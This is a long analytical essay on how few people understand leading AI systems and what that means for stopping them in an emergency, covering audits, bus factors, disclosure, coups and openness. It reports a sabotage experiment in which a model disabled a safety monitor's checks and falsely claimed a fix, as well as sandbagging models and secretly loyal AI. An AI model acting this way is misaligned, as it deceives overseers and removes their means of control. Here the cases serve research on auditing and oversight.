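When a model explains itself truthfully, the easiest method is to read the explanation. But judging whether the explanation is true may require knowing how the model was trained, as in the Google run with the misplaced penalty. Knowledge of the training could therefore matter even to auditors who never look at the weights.

Planted rules are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the open-weight model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The labels on the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When an AI investigator changed them to "a" and "b", it occurred only once in 30 attempts.

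Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict their outcomes. This predictor received a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would alter the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internals, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. This held for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

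The experiments with edited prompts, by contrast, worked well for diagnosing faults, and each full investigation cost one or two dollars. Anyone who can run a model many times can do this without knowing anything about its weights. A company whose agent deletes backups, for example, might run a copy of it on dummy files and change one instruction at a time. This weakens premise 2 for faults that people can reproduce safely. The method is less useful when a fault appears only in rare conditions, or when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

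All these percentages also depend on how the researchers made the models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They matched how often the quirk appeared across the models in each set, but the tools still found some quirks far more easily than others.

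Researchers usually plant a quirk by further training a finished model on examples of it. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, the tools often revealed less. They usually revealed much less when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. An auditor who does well in a game may therefore do worse on a real fault, and a tool that fails on one set of planted faults may still work on another.

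### From finding a fault to acting on it

Finding a fault covers noticing it and part of diagnosing it, but to intervene, somebody must also decide what to do about it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that decision. The experiment tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models in the test had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not learned to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of these three disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

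An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who normally assesses Anthropic's new models then read some of the most suspicious conversations. He identified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. The conversations had contained evidence against the other two, but it was hard to find among the thousands of less serious oddities in the agent's report. The researcher needed to know what to look for in a model's behaviour, but did not need to read its internals.

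Concealment has been much harder to deal with. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when the team could also train them.

Some evidence suggests that access to a model's internals can also help with correction. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three aims in each of two models. One aim was to promote a fictional brand of dessert. The researchers located the internal activity associated with each aim, and when they suppressed it as the model wrote, the aim disappeared from the test answers. However, they already had text that showed the aims, and they had added each aim through a small, separate piece of training. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might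 be harder to isolate.

None of these audits resembled an emergency, because no model was causing harm while the auditors worked. The auditors had deadlines, but a team that ran out of time only lost the game. Taylor and colleagues, for example, allowed their team 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second. An auditor who found a fault after 100 hours would succeed in the game but fail the timing condition if the last backup had gone after ten hours. The operator experiments did measure speed, and the right explanation saved a few seconds per procedure and prevented many wrong actions. But the participants operated a toy panel or a simulated plant, with nothing real at stake.

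None of the experiments described here varied how many people understood the system, so they do not test premise 4. The closest result comes from Anthropic's auditing agents. A single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run separately, the success rate rose from 13 to 42 percent. This supports the idea that several investigators can make up for one another's mistakes, even when they have the same tools and information. But these were AI agents with no jobs to protect and no manager to persuade, and the researchers had already arranged for their findings to be collected. To test the premise on people, researchers could explain a system to one operator in some teams and to several in others, then give every team the same fault and the same few minutes to stop the system.

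## How few people understand the leading systems, and when few is too few

No AI company has published a count of the people who understand its leading model, so the evidence for premise 3 is indirect. Some of it comes from ordinary software, where researchers can estimate how many people a project depends on, and some comes from what AI companies do and don't tell outsiders.

### The bus factor

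The bus factor of a project, also called its truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose loss would leave it without enough knowledge to continue. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list for the programming language Python whether Python would survive if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. The employee had just come from a meeting where this risk was the main objection to using Python.

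Avelino and colleagues estimated the bus factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To find out who could probably maintain each file, they scored everyone who had changed it:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for anyone else. D is the number of changes that person has made to it, and A is the number of changes other people have made. Creating a file counts about as much as making seven later changes. Roughly, a person counts as an author of the file if their score is more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the person who is an author of the most files, then the next, until more than half of the project's files have no author left. The bus factor is the number of people it has removed.

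The bus factor was one for 45 of the projects and two for another 42, so losing two people could have crippled about two thirds of them. Backbone, a JavaScript library, had 248 contributors and a bus factor of two. Linux, an operating system, had the highest bus factor, 57. But the estimates depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing other programs, had a bus factor of 250 counting its thousands of short installation recipes and 2 without them.

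Developers from 62 of the projects gave usable answers when asked whether losing these people would cause trouble. Those from 30 projects agreed at least partly that it would, those from 27 disagreed, and the rest were unclear. Those who disagreed mostly said somebody else could take over. Three projects had already lost their only main author. Two survived, and the third was nearly inactive. In one of the surviving projects, problems went unresolved for a long time before a volunteer stepped in. The other had good documentation and people ready to teach newcomers.

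A bus factor of one is therefore a warning, but a project can survive losing its only expert, at least when it has months to recover. An AI company doesn't have months if its only expert is asleep while an agent deletes backups. Open-source projects can also find a replacement among the people who have read the code, whereas a company with a closed model can only turn to its own staff. Nor does the bus factor account for experts sharing an employer. If 30 engineers at one company understand a model, its bus factor may be 30, but a single bankruptcy, court order or decision by the chief executive could affect all of them at once.

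### What AI companies disclose

Nobody outside an AI company can calculate its bus factor, because that requires the record of who changed which file. Even that record would omit much of what people know about the training recipe and the model's internal computations, because it covers only the code. Outsiders usually can't even see how many teams work on a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only three of 13 companies disclosed how they organise the employees who build and deploy their main model. The three were AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, none of which makes the most powerful models.

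The index is the most thorough measure of what AI companies tell the public, and the 2025 edition is the latest. A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the size of the training data or the rules for using the model. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table gives total scores and, below them, the percentage of points that six of the companies earned in some subjects.

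| | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total score** | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 32 | 14 | 41 |
| How the company got its data | 100 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 31 |
| What the data contain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Computing power used | 100 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 11 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 38 |
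| Risks | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Rules for users | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

The companies say most about how customers may use a model and least about how they made it. That fits premise 3, because the training recipe is among the things someone diagnosing a fault most needs to know. Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily mean disclosing how it was made. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, scored only 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM's score shows a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM's model cost only about $10 million to develop, and the company probably had fewer secrets worth protecting.

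The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this exaggerates the decline. More than half of the questions were new in 2025, and Wan and colleagues made some of the old ones stricter. They also collected the information on Anthropic and five other companies themselves, because those companies did not submit a report. The models they assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, have since had several successors.

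The index also measures disclosure rather than understanding. A low score is good evidence that outsiders lack some kinds of design knowledge, since they can't study a training recipe they haven't seen. But a company can score high even if nobody has read what it published.

### Models that outsiders never see

People learn a lot about a released model just by using it. Researchers at Amazon, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards without working at Anthropic. If a company uses a model only internally, even this knowledge stays with its staff.

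Stix, Pistillo and colleagues work at or with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Their 2025 paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. An internal model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than a public one, and the company may use it for its most valuable task, building the next model. Stix and colleagues argue that this gives companies a reason to release less, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a secret advantage over competitors than as a product.

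They also say that companies might use such models with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but that there was no public evidence either way. A year later, little had changed. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, and outsiders have a limited view of how they use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that when users find a problem in a public model, the company often has to respond, but nobody outside can complain about a model they have never used.

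It is less clear whether companies will keep their best models to themselves for good. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also mentioned pressures against keeping models internal, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about what models can do. One suggested that a company might keep the full model and sell weaker versions of it. Outsiders would then learn how the weaker versions behave rather than how the model that matters most does.

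*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies would need to tell outsiders: what an internal model can do, what they use it for, how they limit the risks, and who is in charge. Some new laws require companies to report on these subjects, but mostly to regulators.

Premise 3 is well supported if it is about organisations. A single organisation holds most of the design knowledge for a closed model, and nearly all of it for an internal model. The evidence about the number of people is much weaker. A large company may have hundreds of employees who each understand some part of a model, and nobody has published a better figure than Kokotajlo's forecast of a few dozen.

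### When AI writes the code

The number of people who understand the leading systems may also be falling inside the companies. Naur argued that programmers have to build a theory of the code they write, and they may not build one when they accept code from a model. In 2024 Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, according to Stix and colleagues. They also quote Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

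These percentages don't show how much understanding the companies have lost. Two engineers would both report that AI wrote all of their code even if one decided exactly what the program should do and checked every line, while the other just asked for a program and accepted whatever worked.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on how using an AI assistant affects learning. The experiment gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant, which could write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

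InfoQ (2026) reported that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer would need most if a system started misbehaving. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

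How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
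| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and used a library that was new to everyone, so it can't show how much an experienced engineer forgets after a year of delegating. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write whole programs without the user asking questions along the way.

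In an early trial run, 35 percent of the people who were told not to use AI used it anyway. A company that wants its engineers to keep practising without AI might have the same trouble.

Delegation could also make the bus factor misleading. Avelino and colleagues' method relies on the record of who submitted each change, so an engineer who submits a file that a model wrote would normally count as its author. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates this problem. A project's measured bus factor could stay at ten while the number of people who can repair the project falls to two.

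AI can explain code to people who didn't write it, at any hour and as often as they ask. This could spread design knowledge faster than documentation has. But it creates a new dependence if the model explaining a system is the one people may have to stop, or a closely related model.

### How many people are enough?

A few people who understand a system may be enough to stop it. One person pressed the shutdown button at Chernobyl, and one man registered the web domain that stopped most of the WannaCry attack. Premise 4 therefore needs a reason to expect small groups to fail more often than large ones, and simple arithmetic gives one.

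Suppose n people understand a system well enough to notice a danger, and any of them can stop it. Each one notices and acts with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given person fails is 1 − p, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that somebody acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has an independent 30 percent chance of stopping the system (p = 0.3), a group of three stops it 66 percent of the time and a group of 30 stops it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The larger group does better because all 30 people are very unlikely to be asleep, distracted or wrong at once.

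That calculation assumes independence. If some shared cause silences everyone in 20 percent of emergencies, the formula becomes 0.8 × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

| People who understand and can act | Chance that someone acts if all are independent | Chance if a shared cause silences everyone 20 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 80% |

However many people the company adds, the chance that somebody acts can't exceed 80 percent. Going from three people to ten helps a lot, but after that, removing the shared cause that could silence everyone is better than training more people. For example, 30 people could be split evenly between two separate organisations, each with a 20 percent chance that something silences everyone there. If the two causes are independent, the chance that somebody acts rises from 80 to 96 percent. Shared understanding therefore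 has to include more than one organisation.

Several things could silence a whole group:

- **One employer.** A manager can tell every informed person that somebody else is handling the problem, or forbid them to touch the system. If they all work for that manager, they all hear the same thing.
- **One incentive.** Employees who own shares in the company may all lose money if it withdraws its main product. Nobody has to lie for this to matter. They only have to look a little less hard.
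- **One mistaken theory.** At Boeing, the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds survived for years in spite of the company's own tests. More engineers who made the same assumption would not have helped.
- **One compromised tool.** If everyone relies on the same software to monitor a model, one fault can blind them all. So can sabotage, like that of the safety monitor in Anthropic's audit experiment.

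Most of these are more likely in a company that keeps its model secret, because the people who understand the model share an employer and probably have the same tools and training. AI assistants could add another if engineers at competing companies all ask the same model whether something looks dangerous.

The numbers in the model are invented. Nobody has measured p for an AI emergency, and it probably isn't the same for everyone. It may also fall as the group grows, because each person assumes that someone else has already raised the alarm. If p dropped from 30 percent to about 3.5 percent, a group of 30 would do no better than a group of three. So a company that trains more people to recognise a danger also has to make clear whose job it is to respond.

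### People who don't want to stop the system

So far the model assumes that anyone who notices the danger wants to end it. But the few people who understand a system might be the ones using it to do harm, and then p is zero for all of them. Hibbard worried about this when he wrote about corrupt designers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) have developed the most detailed version of the worry. Their argument, summarised in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, is that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and an attempt to seize power fails if enough of them refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of this work in their place, so a small group, or perhaps one person, could seize power without persuading many others. The most likely candidates are heads of state,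 military officials and leaders of the top AI projects, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president who replaced officials with such systems would no longer face the officials' resistance. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model later helped to run an army or write the next generation of models, the loyalty could spread with it. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use powerful AI that nobody else has. Internal deployment makes this easier, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

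This supports premise 4 in a different way. If only three plotters understand a model, adding one honest outsider with a 30 percent chance of noticing and acting would make people safer, while adding 27 more plotters would not. A secret loyalty is also hard to see in a model's ordinary behaviour. Honest outsiders would have to look for it much as the auditors looked for planted aims, and the auditors did not always succeed.

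One objection is that AI systems can't yet replace soldiers and officials. This objection has weakened as models have improved, but a model that beats experts at a task would still have to be put in charge of it. Governments would first have to give AI systems control of weapons and offices, and people could oppose that while it was happening.

A plotter also probably couldn't trust the AI. Nobody can yet verify what a leading model will do in a new situation, and a plotter who has replaced human helpers with AI has fewer people to check on it. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and end up handing power to a system that nobody controls, which would be at least as bad for everyone else as the plotter holding power.

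Competition makes exclusive access harder to keep, and a rival company with a similar model could help defend against a coup. This protection works only while the leading companies have similarly capable models and know what models their rivals have. A company that used its internal models to improve its next ones might pull ahead without anyone noticing.

The risk of creating more potential plotters is a good reason not to share the ability to use a dangerous model more widely. It is a weaker reason to withhold knowledge of the model's design, since an auditor can look for a secret loyalty without being able to command many copies of the model.

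### The unilateralist's curse

Giving more people the ability to stop a system also raises the chance that someone stops it by mistake. Suppose the system is working properly but looks suspicious, and each person who can stop it has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly doing so. With three people, the chance of a wrong stop is 3 percent. With 30, it is 26 percent. Over ten such false alarms, the group of 30 would have about a 95 percent chance of stopping the system needlessly at least once.

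Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem in general terms. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and they all want the best for everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than they should, because the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of it, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

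Bostrom and colleagues recommend more conformity. Someone tempted to act alone should consider what the others think. If 29 equally well-informed colleagues have seen the same readings and left the system running, that is some evidence that it is safe.

But the same reasoning can lead to disaster. Dyatlov remembered the control room at Chernobyl as quiet, with nobody seeming concerned. If everyone takes the others' calm as evidence, nobody acts, and the larger group loses the advantage it had in the model. Conformity prevents wrong stops by making people less independent, but premise 4 requires independence. A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and defends acting without permission.

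Whether it is worse to miss an emergency or to shut down needlessly depends on what the system does. With the numbers used here, going from three people to 30 raises the chance of a correct stop by 34 percentage points in a real emergency, and the chance of a wrong stop by 23 points in each false alarm. If there are 100 false alarms for every real emergency, the larger group is worth having only if missing the emergency would do more than about 67 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. It easily would if the emergency could kill thousands and the shutdown would interrupt a chatbot for an afternoon. It may not if the system runs a hospital, where a needless shutdown could also kill someone.

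A company can avoid much of this trade-off by requiring more than one person to agree. If any three of the 30 can stop the system together, but nobody can do it alone, the results are better than with either of the simpler rules:

| Who can stop the system | Chance of a correct stop in an emergency | Chance of a wrong stop in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 3 people | 66% | 3% |
| Any one of 30 people | over 99.9% | 26% |
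| Any 3 of 30 people, acting together | 99.8% | 0.3% |

These figures again assume that people judge independently. A false rumour could persuade three people as easily as one, and a shared cause could still silence all 30. Finding two colleagues who agree also takes time, so the rule would suit a fault that develops over hours better than one over seconds.

### Understanding without authority

The rule works because 30 people understand the system and none of them has the authority to stop it alone. The number of people who understand the system is easy to confuse with the number who can stop it alone, and companies can change one without changing the other.

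If 30 people understand a system but only one manager can approve a shutdown, stopping it depends on that manager. Suppose somebody nearly always notices the danger and the manager agrees to a shutdown half the time. The system then stops in about 50 percent of emergencies, which is worse than the 66 percent for three people who can each act alone. Boeing's engineers were in this position with MCAS, and training another hundred engineers would not have changed who made the decision. Giving authority to people who don't understand the system is no better, since they may not know what to switch off, as happened with the players in RAND's exercises.

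A second group with authority also adds little if it consists of the same people. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models, and in principle its board could overrule the company's. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. If the company's board made a mistake about a dangerous model, most of the foundation directors responsible for correcting it would have been members of the board that made it.

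## The case for and against publishing a system's design

If everyone who understands a model works for one company, publishing the model's design is the most direct way to let people outside the company learn it. Full publication means releasing the code, the training recipe and the weights to anyone. Regulators, universities and rival companies could then study the model without asking permission, but thieves could too. Premise 5 holds for full publication only if the help from regulators, universities and rival companies outweighs the harm from thieves.

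### Bostrom's case against openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most careful account of the dangers. Bostrom took openness to mean developers publishing their source code and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He asked how this would affect a race to build superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people.

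Developers racing to build an AI system differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. Publication gives them all the same algorithms and code, so only computing power and data still separate them. This shrinks the leader's margin and leaves more developers close behind.

The leader may then be unable to pause. Bostrom imagined that designing and testing the controls for a new AI takes six months, and that nobody can start until the rest of the system works. The leader can do this work and stay ahead only if:

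lead over the nearest careless rival > time the safety work takes

If safety work takes six months, a developer with a nine-month lead could finish it with three months to spare. If publishing the design cut that lead to two months, a careless rival could launch its own system four months before the work was done. The lead matters only for safety work that has to wait for the finished system, because developers can do the rest in advance.

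Openness also increases the number of rivals, and Bostrom expected that in a large enough group at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. The arithmetic is the same as for people who can stop a system, but here a smaller group is safer. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of launching recklessly, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with three developers and 79 percent with 30.

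A narrow lead may also keep a developer from using a safe system. If the safe version of an AI ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could use the slow version while looking for a faster safe design or persuading other countries to ban the unsafe kind. If a developer with a narrow lead used the slow version, its rivals would overtake it.

Bostrom also thought openness might speed up AI research and leave the world less time to prepare. He argued that safety researchers already share most of their work, so they would gain less from a general move towards openness than researchers working to make AI more powerful. He gave this little weight because he expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress.

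Finally, openness could spread one flaw through many systems, because developers who can copy a published design have less reason to invent their own. Some advocates of openness hope that if many people have powerful AIs, the rest can contain any that goes wrong, but having many AIs doesn't protect people if they all have the same fault. Openness would probably also bring in more developers, so Bostrom could not tell whether the AIs would end up more alike or less alike.

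He accepted several arguments for openness. Openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI, a danger close to the one Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later described. It could have the opposite effect if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, because a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work. Outsiders may also improve safety more than performance, because developers soon find out if they have overestimated what an AI can do but may not find out if they have overestimated how safe it is. Rivals also have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits whoever wins.

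Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and he favoured openness about safety methods and goals much more than openness about code. He had no data on how openness affects a race. He wrote when the leading companies still published much of their research, so he was considering small increases from an already high level of openness.

### Dr. Amoral and Hibbard's replies

A simpler version of the argument had appeared in December 2015, just after the founders of OpenAI announced that they would make their work freely available. *Should AI Be Open?*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015), described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good can hope to win only if she is far ahead, and she loses that lead if she publishes, because Dr.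 Amoral can download her untested design and switch it on. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" determine how soon the AI is switched on.

Alexander relied on two assumptions. The first was that superhuman AI would be very hard to control. The second was a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from an AI as clever as a cow to a superhuman one by simulating many times more neurons. He thought OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy, though he still doubted that anyone needed it.

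Hibbard had already argued against the first assumption in 2008. He expected AI to progress gradually to human level, which would give the public time to get used to weaker AI through voice assistants and household robots, and to start a political debate. He thought years or decades might then pass before any explosive growth, because a brain needs time to learn from the world. Replying to Alexander in 2016, Hibbard added that human-level AI would require computing power that only a few institutions had. He argued that the winner of the race would already be using that power fairly efficiently, so there would be little room for a sudden jump.

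Hibbard has mostly been right so far that progress would be gradual. AI has improved through many intermediate versions, and the public has got to know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nothing like Alexander's jump from cow to superhuman has happened. But Hibbard's reason for expecting a long delay after human level now looks weak. Language models train for weeks or months, mostly on text that people have already written. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies, so it may help build its successors faster.

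Hibbard's assumption about computing power has only partly held up. Training a leading model still takes more chips than most careless builders can get. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in model capabilities, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power goes into training Anthropic's models. He still thought computing power might be the most important resource for AI research. Publishing a design reveals its algorithms, so if Kaplan is right, it would help a rival more than Hibbard supposed, at least if the rival has a data centre.

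Hibbard also expected governments to find secret projects by looking for their large computers. A data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see which unreleased models it is running.

Hibbard's best reply to Alexander was to ask how anyone knows that Dr. Good really is good, an objection that doesn't depend on a forecast. He pointed out that trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what its emissions software did. When designs are secret, the public has to take each developer's word for how careful it is.

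Alexander compared open AI to sending every household instructions for an unstable atomic bomb made from car parts. Hibbard had rejected such comparisons in 2008. He argued that people who hold the secret of a nuclear weapon have good reason not to use it, because using it would destroy wealth and their legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful.

In early 2016, OpenAI's founders were already planning to become less open. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which the company released in 2024, that being less open would make sense as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Bostrom had considered a plan like this. A developer that publishes early gives up little, because its ideas would probably have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous.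 But if it can stop publishing at any time, nobody can count on it to share the final result, and the hope that it would was one of the main reasons for openness.

### What secrecy does to an organisation

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz would have doubted Alexander's assumption that a careful developer would stay careful if it worked in secret. In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about military technology, Kantrowitz (1989) distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of money, politics or prestige. A critic in open science can attack a cherished error at a meeting or in a journal, but a critic in a secret project has to win a political fight inside the organisation. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds looks like a cherished error, since abandoning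 it could have meant redesigning MCAS.

Kantrowitz thought the damage from secrecy grew over time. People see colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and get away with it, and then they do the same. But a new organisation created for an emergency, like the scientific teams of the Second World War, may work well in secret for a short time before the bad habits spread.

This exception could apply to Bostrom's pause. A company that had been open about its designs until then might keep its good habits through six months of secrecy, but one that had hidden its designs for years would start with whatever habits it had already picked up.

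Kantrowitz had little evidence, and he admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness. His main example was cryptography, where the US National Security Agency (NSA) had objected that a handful of outside mathematicians might reveal to other countries that those countries' codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a small open group to find things that large secret ones would miss.

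But secret research had successes too. In 1974, code designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academic researchers published the method only around 1990. Private companies also develop good products in secret for decades. Competition may correct their mistakes, but mainly those customers can see. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days, but they would probably not notice if a model were secretly loyal to one person.

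### Do people inspect published designs?

Hibbard hoped that many minds would search for errors, but this requires people to read what developers publish. In ordinary software, people have sometimes failed to do so for years.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. One computer could send another a short message, state how long it was, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message. If somebody sent one character and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for two years before a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. By then perhaps half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

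Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Anyone could have read the code, but many companies that depended on it seem to have assumed that someone else had read it.

In the XZ case, an attacker took advantage of a project's openness. A single overworked volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers. The attacker disguised part of the backdoor as test data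 and left the script that activated it out of the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that logging in was taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most stable versions of Linux. Freund was lucky to notice the delay, but he could diagnose the problem himself because the software was open. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report a slow login to the manufacturer.

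Secret code is not obviously safer. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, yet the NSA found the flaw that the WannaCry worm later used, and kept it secret to use for spying. Somebody obtained the agency's attack program and published it in April 2017, a month before the worm spread. Famous cases can't settle whether open or closed software is safer overall, because outsiders rarely hear about the flaws that a company finds and fixes privately.

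### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has made it much easier for both defenders and attackers to search code for flaws. PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, was a large test of this. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had been in its public code for more than a decade. They let an attacker without a password run programs on a server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

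*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a PHP developer had spotted one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, and every proposed fix had a drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, and the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, later called this a "structural failure".

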